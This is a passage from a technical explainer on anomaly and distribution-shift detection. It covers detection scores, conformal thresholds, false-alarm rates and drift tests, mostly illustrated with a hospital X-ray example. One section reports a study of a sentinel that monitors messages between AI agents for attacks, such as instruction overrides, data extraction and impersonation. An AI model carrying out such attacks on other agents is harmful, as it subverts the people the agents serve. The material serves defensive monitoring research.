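| Reconstruction error | Nothing | A pass through the autoencoder |
| Likelihood | Nothing | A pass through the generative model |
| Mahalanobis | Features | A distance to each category average |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | A search through the stored reference data |
| MSP, energy | Logits or probabilities for MSP, logits for energy | Almost none |

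Storage can also matter. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, computes 2,048 features for each image. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images, a Mahalanobis sentinel stores about 6 million numbers, and a nearest-neighbour sentinel that keeps the features of every training image stores about 2.6 billion.

Access to the model often determines the choice of score before cost does. If a hospital buys a classifier that returns only a diagnosis, the hospital cannot compute a score from the classifier's features or logits. It would have to train its own autoencoder or generative model, or measure distances in another network's features.

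### What the primary model's features leave out

Scores based on features or logits can use only what the primary model has learned, which Li and colleagues argue is a basic flaw. Training a classifier to tell its known categories apart doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

A small network trained on three CIFAR-10 categories, airplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy and was then shown images of dogs. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a network needs little more than signs of a furry animal, and dogs have those too. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

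To see how far the problem extends to larger models, Li and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet against three sets of unfamiliar images: textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 categories. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and unfamiliar images. A real sentinel would not have those unfamiliar examples, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any score based on the features could achieve. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets from normal images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

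The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and kept only the number of directions that worked best for each unfamiliar set. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between sets, and those chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. So a builder who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like doesn't know which features to keep.

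Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with documents, text and images. The study's detector switched off parts of a network and recorded how the network's features changed. Across 19 tests, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples identified novel inputs from these records with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The gap was sometimes wide. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic left out of training, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors without labels only 0.51 to 0.60.

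### Uncertainty about the label is not novelty

MSP and energy have a further problem. A classifier can be unsure about a perfectly normal input and sure about a foreign one.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these images than about others, even though they come from the classifiers' training data. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In contrast, the classifiers were as confident about striped textures as about normal images, and every logit-based score performed close to chance on them.

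When they set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models and the three unfamiliar sets. They found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The scores failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from photo captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly, and failing to flag them may have done little harm.

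In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how well different scores distinguish a model's errors from novel inputs. They averaged results over 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. GRAM, one of the methods they compared, checks activation statistics throughout the network, not just in the last layer.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
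| Correctly classified from unfamiliar images | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Misclassified from unfamiliar images | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Correctly classified from misclassified images | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

GRAM's score did not depend on whether the classifier was right, so it is a purer measure of unfamiliarity but useless for catching errors on familiar images. MSP is better for catching those errors, which fits Jaeger and colleagues' finding that plain softmax confidence is hard to beat at predicting failures. A low MSP is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that the input is new.

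Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies:

- Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. If normal and unfamiliar inputs have the same features they also have the same logits, so combining the scores cannot separate them.
- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. It improved detection on most test sets, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in an unfamiliar style or with added noise.
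- Some methods measure how uncertain the classifier's own parameters are, for example by training several copies and checking whether they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows, although the world contains just as many unfamiliar things as before. In a test with three categories, detection got worse as the researchers added normal data.
- A classifier can have an extra category for "anything else". They trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans there, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the known categories.

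### Does the argument apply to a separate sentinel?

Li and colleagues argue mostly against detectors that reuse a classifier's features or outputs. A sentinel can instead have its own network, trained on other data for another purpose, which may well have learned how dogs differ from cats. So the overlap between dogs and cats in a three-category classifier need not prevent a separate sentinel from telling them apart.

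It is still hard to know which differences matter. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test, with a collection of 655 photographs that are in ImageNet by mistake and belong to none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled "electric ray". The models tested include SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text and had no special training on ImageNet. It can measure how well an image matches any written label.

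With only the names of the 1,000 known categories and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the best score from SigLIP 2 missed 71.8% of the foreign photographs. The sentinel did better when it also had a list of labels outside ImageNet and flagged images that matched these better than the known names. It missed 51.3% when a language model wrote the list by naming about 20 close relatives of each known category, and 6.0% when the list contained the true labels of the foreign photographs.

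SigLIP 2's features therefore contain nearly all the information the sentinel needs. The sentinel still lacks advance information about what to look for, and a separate network trained on normal data, including an autoencoder or a flow, cannot supply it. Li and colleagues' criticism of generative models applies to autoencoders and flows because they also model only the normal half of the comparison.

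### Why no method can detect everything

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm that learns only from normal examples is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance on every kind of anomaly, however many examples it sees, if normal and anomalous inputs may overlap. They also proved that such a guarantee can be impossible even when the two never overlap.

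*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this second result. The result holds because any finite set of normal examples has gaps between them. Later inputs that fall in those gaps could be normal or anomalous, and the reference data would look the same either way. A sentinel that accepts these inputs therefore risks missing anomalies, and one that rejects them risks raising false alarms.

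They also show that if a share α of future inputs is anomalous, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every such world. With 10% anomalies, this limit is 9%. A sentinel that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no sentinel.

These statements describe the worst case, and an extra assumption can change the answer. Suppose every anomaly lies more than some known distance τ from every normal input. The sentinel can then accept any input within τ of a reference example and reject the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference data grows. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the normal data also fits within a region of known size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough.

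That number can be enormous. Covering a line of length 1 with points 0.1 apart takes about 10 points, a square with sides of length 1 takes about 100, and a 20-dimensional cube takes about 10²⁰. In practice, the builder also doesn't know τ. The assumption is most plausible when anomalies are very different from normal data. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both clearly differ from those of normal images. A knee X-ray among chest X-rays could meet that condition, but a rare lung disease probably would not. Fang and colleagues also conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

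### How the methods compare in 2026

Recent benchmarks support this. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight image classifiers. For EVA-02, the most accurate classifier, they reported the best of the 21 scores on each set of unfamiliar images, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

| Unfamiliar images | Share missed | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | ViM |
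| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Mahalanobis++ or a close variant performed best on Fi-ImageNet-1k for six of the eight classifiers, but every combination of classifier and score missed at least 64.4% of the foreign photographs. These photographs are unusually hard to detect because people had originally accepted them as members of the known categories.

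The results in the easier rows may overstate performance. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each set after seeing the results, which a builder facing unknown anomalies cannot do. In addition, EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues noticed that models trained on ImageNet-21k detect ImageNet-OOD much better, presumably because their training data included such objects.

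Mistakes in the reference data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran tested a detector on memos, a class of documents that was supposed to be unfamiliar, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as normal. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

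The ranking of scores also depends on how the primary model was trained. Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that a detector's benchmark performance may not hold in deployment, although *SABRE* (2026), which presents a way to choose detectors on a limited budget, notes that researchers often assume it will. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 scores on their 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same images. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of score and model explained another 21%, far more than either the score or the model alone. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely from model to model. GRAM ranked second and varied much less.

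Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly among models with more advanced training. One such training technique, MixUp, blends pairs of training images, and it made the features and logits of normal and unfamiliar images overlap more. For models with this kind of training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM. They consider the top methods on established benchmarks reliable for models with standard training.

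Outside image classification, the same kinds of score can do little better than chance. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on 264 combinations of model and data, using models that predict the properties of materials. The best detector, based on cosine distance, had an average AUROC of 0.531. Even classifiers trained with labels reached only 0.554, so the features seem to hold almost no information about which materials are unfamiliar.

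## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The usual way to choose a threshold for any of these scores needs only normal data:

1. Set aside some clean inputs that played no part in training the sentinel. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each of them.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate.
4. Set the threshold at the score that only this share of the calibration inputs exceeds.

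If the imagined hospital has 1,000 clean chest X-rays and accepts a false positive rate of 1%, it sets the threshold at the 11th-highest score, so that ten of the images, or 1%, exceed it.

The calibration inputs have to be new to the sentinel because it tends to score its own training data as more normal than anything else. This may be why DataEval's autoencoder flagged 7.3% of new images of familiar digits, although its threshold rejected only 5% of the training images. The inputs also have to be clean. An unchecked sample of 1,000 images from this hospital would contain about one unsuitable X-ray. That hardly matters at a false positive rate of 1%, but at 0.1% a single knee X-ray could set the threshold.

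### Conformal p-values

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that people often choose thresholds by intuition or by looking at a plot, and so can't say how often they will flag normal inputs by mistake. Conformal anomaly detection answers that question by converting each score into a p-value. With n calibration inputs, the p-value of a new input is:

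p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The sentinel raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false positive rate the operator chose.

A normal input is guaranteed to trigger an alarm with probability at most α, for any scoring method and any number of calibration inputs. This is because a normal new image's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. The extra 1s in the formula count the new image itself.

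This argument requires the calibration inputs and the new normal input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Inputs drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A sentinel that scored images at random would also flag 1% of normal X-rays, but only 1% of the knee images it should catch.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected, although the hospital has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an exact formula for how much this matters. If no two scores are equal, the true false positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution:

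true false positive rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

With n calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the spread of the true rate, relative to the target, is about 1/√(nα). With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, the true rate will exceed 15% about one time in 20. With 1,600 inputs, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. But if the target is 1%, even 1,600 inputs leave a real chance that the true rate is above 1.5%.

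Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but these make the detector less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the sentinel can no longer operate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### How drift breaks the guarantee

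Exchangeability fails if normal inputs change after calibration. Suppose the hospital's new scanner produces grainier images, and 5% of good X-rays now exceed a threshold that 1% used to exceed. The formula still returns p-values, but staff who expect 100 false alarms a day will get 500. Time series can violate exchangeability even when nothing has changed, because each reading tends to resemble the one before it.

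Sometimes the reference data is unrepresentative from the start. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of detecting prompts that attack a language model. If the operator selects clean reference prompts according to who wrote them, harmless prompts from other people may look different, and the guarantee does not apply.

An operator who knows how the mix of normal inputs has changed can correct for it by weighting the calibration scores. If patients over 70 made up 30% of the calibration set and now make up 60% of arrivals, each of their scores should get a weight of 2, and each younger patient's score a weight of 0.57. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that learns such weights, aiming to keep the false alarm rate on target over time. But Hennhöfer and Preisach point out in *Beyond Validity*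 (2026) that weighting cannot make up for kinds of normal input that the calibration set lacks, such as images from a scanner bought later.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a sentinel that meets its target exactly can raise mostly false alarms. Ten of the hospital's 10,000 daily images are unsuitable. Suppose the sentinel detects 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will raise 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so its precision is 9/109, or about 8%.

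In general, if a share π of inputs is unsuitable, the detection rate is r and the false positive rate is f, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision with 9 real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 23% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Many benchmarks, including several in the previous section, use the threshold in the first row. The last rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold would normally also lower the detection rate.

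For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.09%. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so certifying that rate takes at least 1,111 calibration images. With 1,111, the sentinel flags only images that score higher than every calibration image, so a single odd X-ray can set the threshold. By the Beta formula, there is about a 14% chance that the true false positive rate would be more than double the target. Using ten times as many images would reduce the relative spread of the true rate to about a third of what it was.

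The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. A detector that caught both break-ins, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would raise about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real.

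Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a detector far more than missed attacks do. The same is true in the hospital, where raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would improve precision only from 8% to 9%.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors all had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, though it was unclear how well they would perform outside the tests. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Studies of operators at places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

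The lowest tolerable precision depends on how much work or delay each alarm causes. A person can recognise a knee X-ray at a glance, so checking 109 images a day to find 9 bad ones may be worthwhile, but it would not be if every alarm delayed a diagnosis by an hour.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

An operator can also set a target α for the share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs will be normal. Bates and colleagues proved that this holds for conformal p-values, even though those p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

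The number of anomalies the procedure finds still depends on the score. Bates and colleagues ran a version of it on several standard datasets, with a target of 20% false alarms and test sets in which 10% of the inputs were anomalies. It found 98% of the anomalies in the Shuttle dataset, 68% of credit card frauds and 18% of the anomalies in a mammography dataset.

When anomalies are rare, the calibration set may be too small for the procedure to flag anything. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and αk/m does not reach that until k = 10. A perfect score finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3% of them on average if it contains five, because the procedure can then flag them only when enough normal inputs also happen to get very small p-values. For the hospital's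 10 unsuitable images in 10,000, the same target would require 9,999 calibration images.

The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can decide, so it cannot block an image on arrival. Some versions decide on one input at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative in practice.

### What a high AUROC can hide

The AUROC is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. It is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the hospital needs to operate below 1%, which is only a hundredth of that range. A sentinel could detect almost nothing below 1% and still have an AUROC close to 0.99.

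Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores, each with an AUROC of 0.9. At a false positive rate of u, the first score has a detection rate of 1 − (1 − u)⁹ and the second has one of u^(1/9).

| False positive rate | Detection rate, first score | Detection rate, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.8% | 46% |
| 1% | 9% | 60% |
| 10% | 61% | 77% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 93% |

The first score is better at loose thresholds that nobody would use, which makes up for its failure at strict ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to batches of 1,000 inputs, 5% of them anomalies, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 10% false alarms. The procedure detected 0.02% of the anomalies with the first score and 49.5% with the second. With a third score, whose AUROC was only 0.8 but whose performance was more concentrated at strict thresholds, it detected 9.6%.

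The same thing happens with real detectors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector that uses a modified softmax confidence, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN's AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 0.90, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

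They also object that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance for whatever turns up. They recommend choosing it from normal data, or from a separate set of unfamiliar images that is not used in the final test. The second option can produce many false alarms. When they chose ODIN's threshold using CIFAR-100 images as the separate set, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers but flagged almost 20% of normal images, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day at the hospital.

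Many papers report FPR@95 next to the AUROC, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers define it in two opposite ways. Some use it for the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Others use it for the share of anomalies missed when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. An operator with no examples of anomalies can set only the second kind of threshold.

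AUROC may still be good enough for choosing between detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, uses the first meaning of FPR@95. Choosing by AUROC or by FPR@95 gave the same detector for eight of nine types of anomaly. For the hard types, though, even the best detector had a high false positive rate, so a builder who looked only at the ranking would not know that no detector was usable.

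### Raising an alarm when any detector fires

An operator who worries about missed anomalies might run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them fires. The combined false positive rate is at least the highest of the individual rates and at most their sum. Ten independent detectors with a rate of 1% each would together flag 9.6% of normal inputs.

The detection rate rises too, but only if one detector catches what the others miss. The hospital's sentinel already catches 9 of the 10 unsuitable images each day, so a second detector with a false positive rate of 1% can add at most one real alarm and may add 100 false ones. The operator could keep the total false positive rate at 1% by setting each detector's rate to 0.5%, but each would then catch fewer anomalies.

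Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this effect. Their sentinel reads the messages that AI agents send one another while planning a trip. They tested it on 1,000 messages written by a language model, half harmless and half attacks. The attacks included false statements and attempts to override an agent's instructions, extract private data or impersonate another agent.

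The sentinel could use three components. The first was four text patterns that matched phrases typical of attacks. The second looked for suspicious behaviour, such as a burst of messages from one sender. The third was a language model, either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, which gave each message a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of five kinds of attack. The last column below applies the measured rates to traffic in which 1 message in 1,000 is an attack.

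| Sentinel | Attacks caught, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 | 72% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 88% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 4 or rules | 419 | 84 | 83% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3, rules or behaviour | 276 | 58 | 83% | 0.5% |

Adding the rules to Gemma 4 caught no further attacks and added 27 false alarms. The only attacks the rules matched were easy ones, and Gemma 4 had already caught all of those. At one attack per 1,000 messages, about 199 of every 200 alarms from the combination would be false.

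That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult, for example by having some quote attacks. But they also warn that a language model may recognise attacks written by another language model more easily than attacks written by people.

Combining components helped Qwen3, which missed many of the easy attacks that the rules could match. Gosmar and Dahl also tried letting only the two most precise rules raise an alarm alone, while the language model decided everything else. With Gemma 4, this gave the same 419 detections and 57 false alarms as the model alone, and the rules settled 89 messages without a call to the slower model. Requiring the rules and Gemma 4 to agree before raising an alarm cut false alarms to 23, but it cut detections to 130.

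Much of the gap between the two models came from the thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl had set the same thresholds for both models in advance, at 0.70 for attempts to override instructions and 0.50 for everything else. Qwen3 tended to give attacks lower scores, so many scored below the thresholds. The researchers then split the messages in half and used the first half to rescale each model's thresholds for the highest F1, which combines precision and detection rate. On the second half, Qwen3's detection rate rose from 40% to 69% and its false positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. The F1 gap between the models shrank from 0.31 to 0.09.

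But half of these messages were attacks, and F1 depends on that proportion. With one attack per 1,000 messages, the new thresholds would lower Qwen3's precision from about 2.4% to 1.7%. An operator who expects few attacks should therefore choose the threshold using the expected attack rate rather than the rate in the test data.

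## Detecting gradual and sudden change in a stream

A sentinel can detect a change in the mix of inputs, such as the rise in patients over 70, by testing recent inputs in batches (a week's X-rays, for example) or by updating a running statistic whenever a new number arrives. Batch tests can detect many kinds of change, but running statistics are better suited to slow change because they add up differences too small to notice on any one day.

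### Testing a batch against the reference data

Statistical tests tend to work poorly on the many thousands of pixels in an X-ray, so the usual method first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as a network's features or the primary model's output probabilities. A two-sample test then compares the recent data with the reference data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both came from the same distribution. The sentinel raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

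The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one number at a time. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference inputs for which that number is at most z, and F_new(z) the same share among recent inputs. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the number is the patient's age, and the share of patients over 70 rises from 30% to 60%. The share aged 70 or under falls from 70% to 40%, so the gap is at least 0.30. With 10,000 reference images and a batch of 100 new ones, any gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would easily detect this change. If the share over 70 rose only to 35%, the gap could be as small as 0.05, and the batch would need about 800 images for a gap that small to be significant.

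A sentinel that tests K numbers separately, each at the 5% level, will raise too many false alarms. With the Bonferroni correction, it raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/K. This keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, however the numbers are related, but makes each test less sensitive. With ten numbers, the batch needed to detect the small change in age grows from about 800 images to about 1,400. Seldon's library also offers a less strict correction that, like the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the share of false positives.

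Separate tests also miss changes in how the numbers relate to each other. If bright X-rays used to have high contrast and now have low contrast, the distributions of brightness and of contrast could both stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers together. It uses a kernel κ, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, from 1 for identical inputs down towards 0 for very different ones:

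κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is then:

MMD² = (average κ within the reference data) + (average κ within the batch) − 2 × (average κ between the two)

If both samples come from one distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the sentinel pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the real one. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of inputs, which is about 200 million pairs when each sample has 10,000 images.

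Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, known as a domain classifier:

1. Label the reference inputs 0 and the recent inputs 1.
2. Train a classifier on half of each group.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If nothing has changed and the groups are the same size, the classifier should be right about half the time. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, its accuracy must be at least 59% on 100 held-out images, but only 50.8% on 10,000. The operator can also look at the images that the classifier most confidently labels as recent, which often show what has changed.

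### *Failing Loudly*

Researchers had not settled on a good way to detect shift in images when *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods. The main experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Rabanser and colleagues altered the test images and compared 10 to 10,000 of them with unaltered ones, at a 5% significance level. They repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data.

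The alterations included three levels of random noise and three levels of rotating, moving and zooming the images. Other tests used adversarial images, removed images of one category, or combined several changes. The tests usually altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the data.

| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
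| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier's chosen category | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall applied a KS test to each of the ten output probabilities of an ordinary digit or object classifier, with the Bonferroni correction. This is a form of black-box shift detection, so called because it needs only the classifier's outputs. An operator can therefore add it to a model already in use.

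Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed why monitoring a classifier's predictions should work for detecting label shift. Suppose a classifier predicts flu for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If 5% of patients have flu, it predicts flu for 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5% of all patients. If the share with flu rises to 30%, it predicts flu for 31%. The classifier makes many mistakes, but its predictions still change when the share of flu patients does. The method fails only if the classifier predicts flu equally often for both groups. With more categories, the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true category receives each prediction, must be invertible.

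That argument does not apply to noise or rotation, and Rabanser and colleagues were surprised by how well the method detected them. The image classifier had learned from at least 40,000 labelled images, so its probabilities already summarised many of the differences that matter. The domain classifier had to learn what had changed using only half of a small batch. The image classifier also produced only ten numbers to test, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, compared with about 0.00006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

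Detection depended heavily on the strength of the shift and the size of the batch. With 100 images, the KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they detected only 54% of small shifts. The tests were also much less sensitive when only 10% of the images had changed. They detected 25% of these shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector of individual outliers might do better in such cases.

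A large enough batch can also reveal differences that hardly matter. MNIST's training and test images were supposedly split at random, but the tests detected a shift between them. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which tilted slightly to the right in the training set and were more open and centred in the test set. In another experiment, the method detected a shift when photographs showed objects from new angles, although the classifier was just as accurate on them. The operator therefore can't tell from a two-sample test's alarm whether the primary model is making more mistakes.

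Rabanser and colleagues did not test streams in which each input resembles the one before. They also warn that two different sets of images can produce the same numbers after dimensionality reduction, so the method does not protect against a determined attacker.

### What later comparisons changed

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still credited KS tests on a classifier's probabilities with the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments and found that a better-trained domain classifier could beat these tests on large batches.

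They used software that automatically trains and combines many kinds of model, and limited it to five minutes. They also changed the test to compare the model's average output on the two groups of held-out images, instead of counting right and wrong answers. An output of 0.9 then counts for more than one of 0.6, although both would give the same yes-or-no answer.

| Share of shifts detected | 50 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
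|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Better-trained model on raw pixels | 37% | 46% | 67% | 87% |

Much of the domain classifier's poor performance in *Failing Loudly* came from how it was trained. Even with yes-or-no answers, an automatically trained version detected 43% of shifts with 100 images, while the original detected 21%.

The largest difference was on faint noise. With 10,000 images, the new method detected it 80% of the time from raw pixels, but only 3% of the time from the classifier's probabilities. The classifier had learned to give nearly the same answer with or without the noise. Kübler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because using a trained classifier's outputs makes some shifts detectable in small batches but hides others almost completely.

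A hospital with 10,000 X-rays a day has enough data to train a domain classifier, while a clinic with 50 a week would probably do better to monitor the primary model's probabilities. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that both methods succeeded in an earlier comparison on medical images, though their sensitivity depended on the number of images. It also reports that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was less accurate.

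### Why repeating a test causes false alarms

All these experiments tested each batch once, but an operator has to keep testing. A hospital that runs a daily test at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if nothing changes.

Ackerman and colleagues calculate that 81 independent tests at this level have a 98.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. They also simulated a stream of 100 random numbers with a constant mean. From the 20th number onwards, they tested all the numbers so far each time a new one arrived. These 81 tests overlapped heavily, which lowered the chance of a false alarm to about 23%.

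The average run length, which is the average number of observations between false alarms, is more useful for a stream than the error rate of one test. Sequential methods let the operator choose the average run length in advance.

### Control limits and CUSUM

The simplest sequential method is a control limit on a daily number. Suppose the hospital's sentinel flags 100 of its 10,000 images on a normal day. If each image independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is then 130.

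If a scanner fault causes the sentinel to start flagging 300 images a day, the count passes the limit on the first day. If a detector in the scanner is slowly wearing out and the expected count rises by 2 a day, the count reaches the limit of 130 on day 15, ignoring random variation.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess so that many small increases can trigger an alarm together. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace the method to a 1954 paper by Page and give its usual form in quality control:

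U_t = max(0, U_{t−1} + X_t − μ₀ − K)

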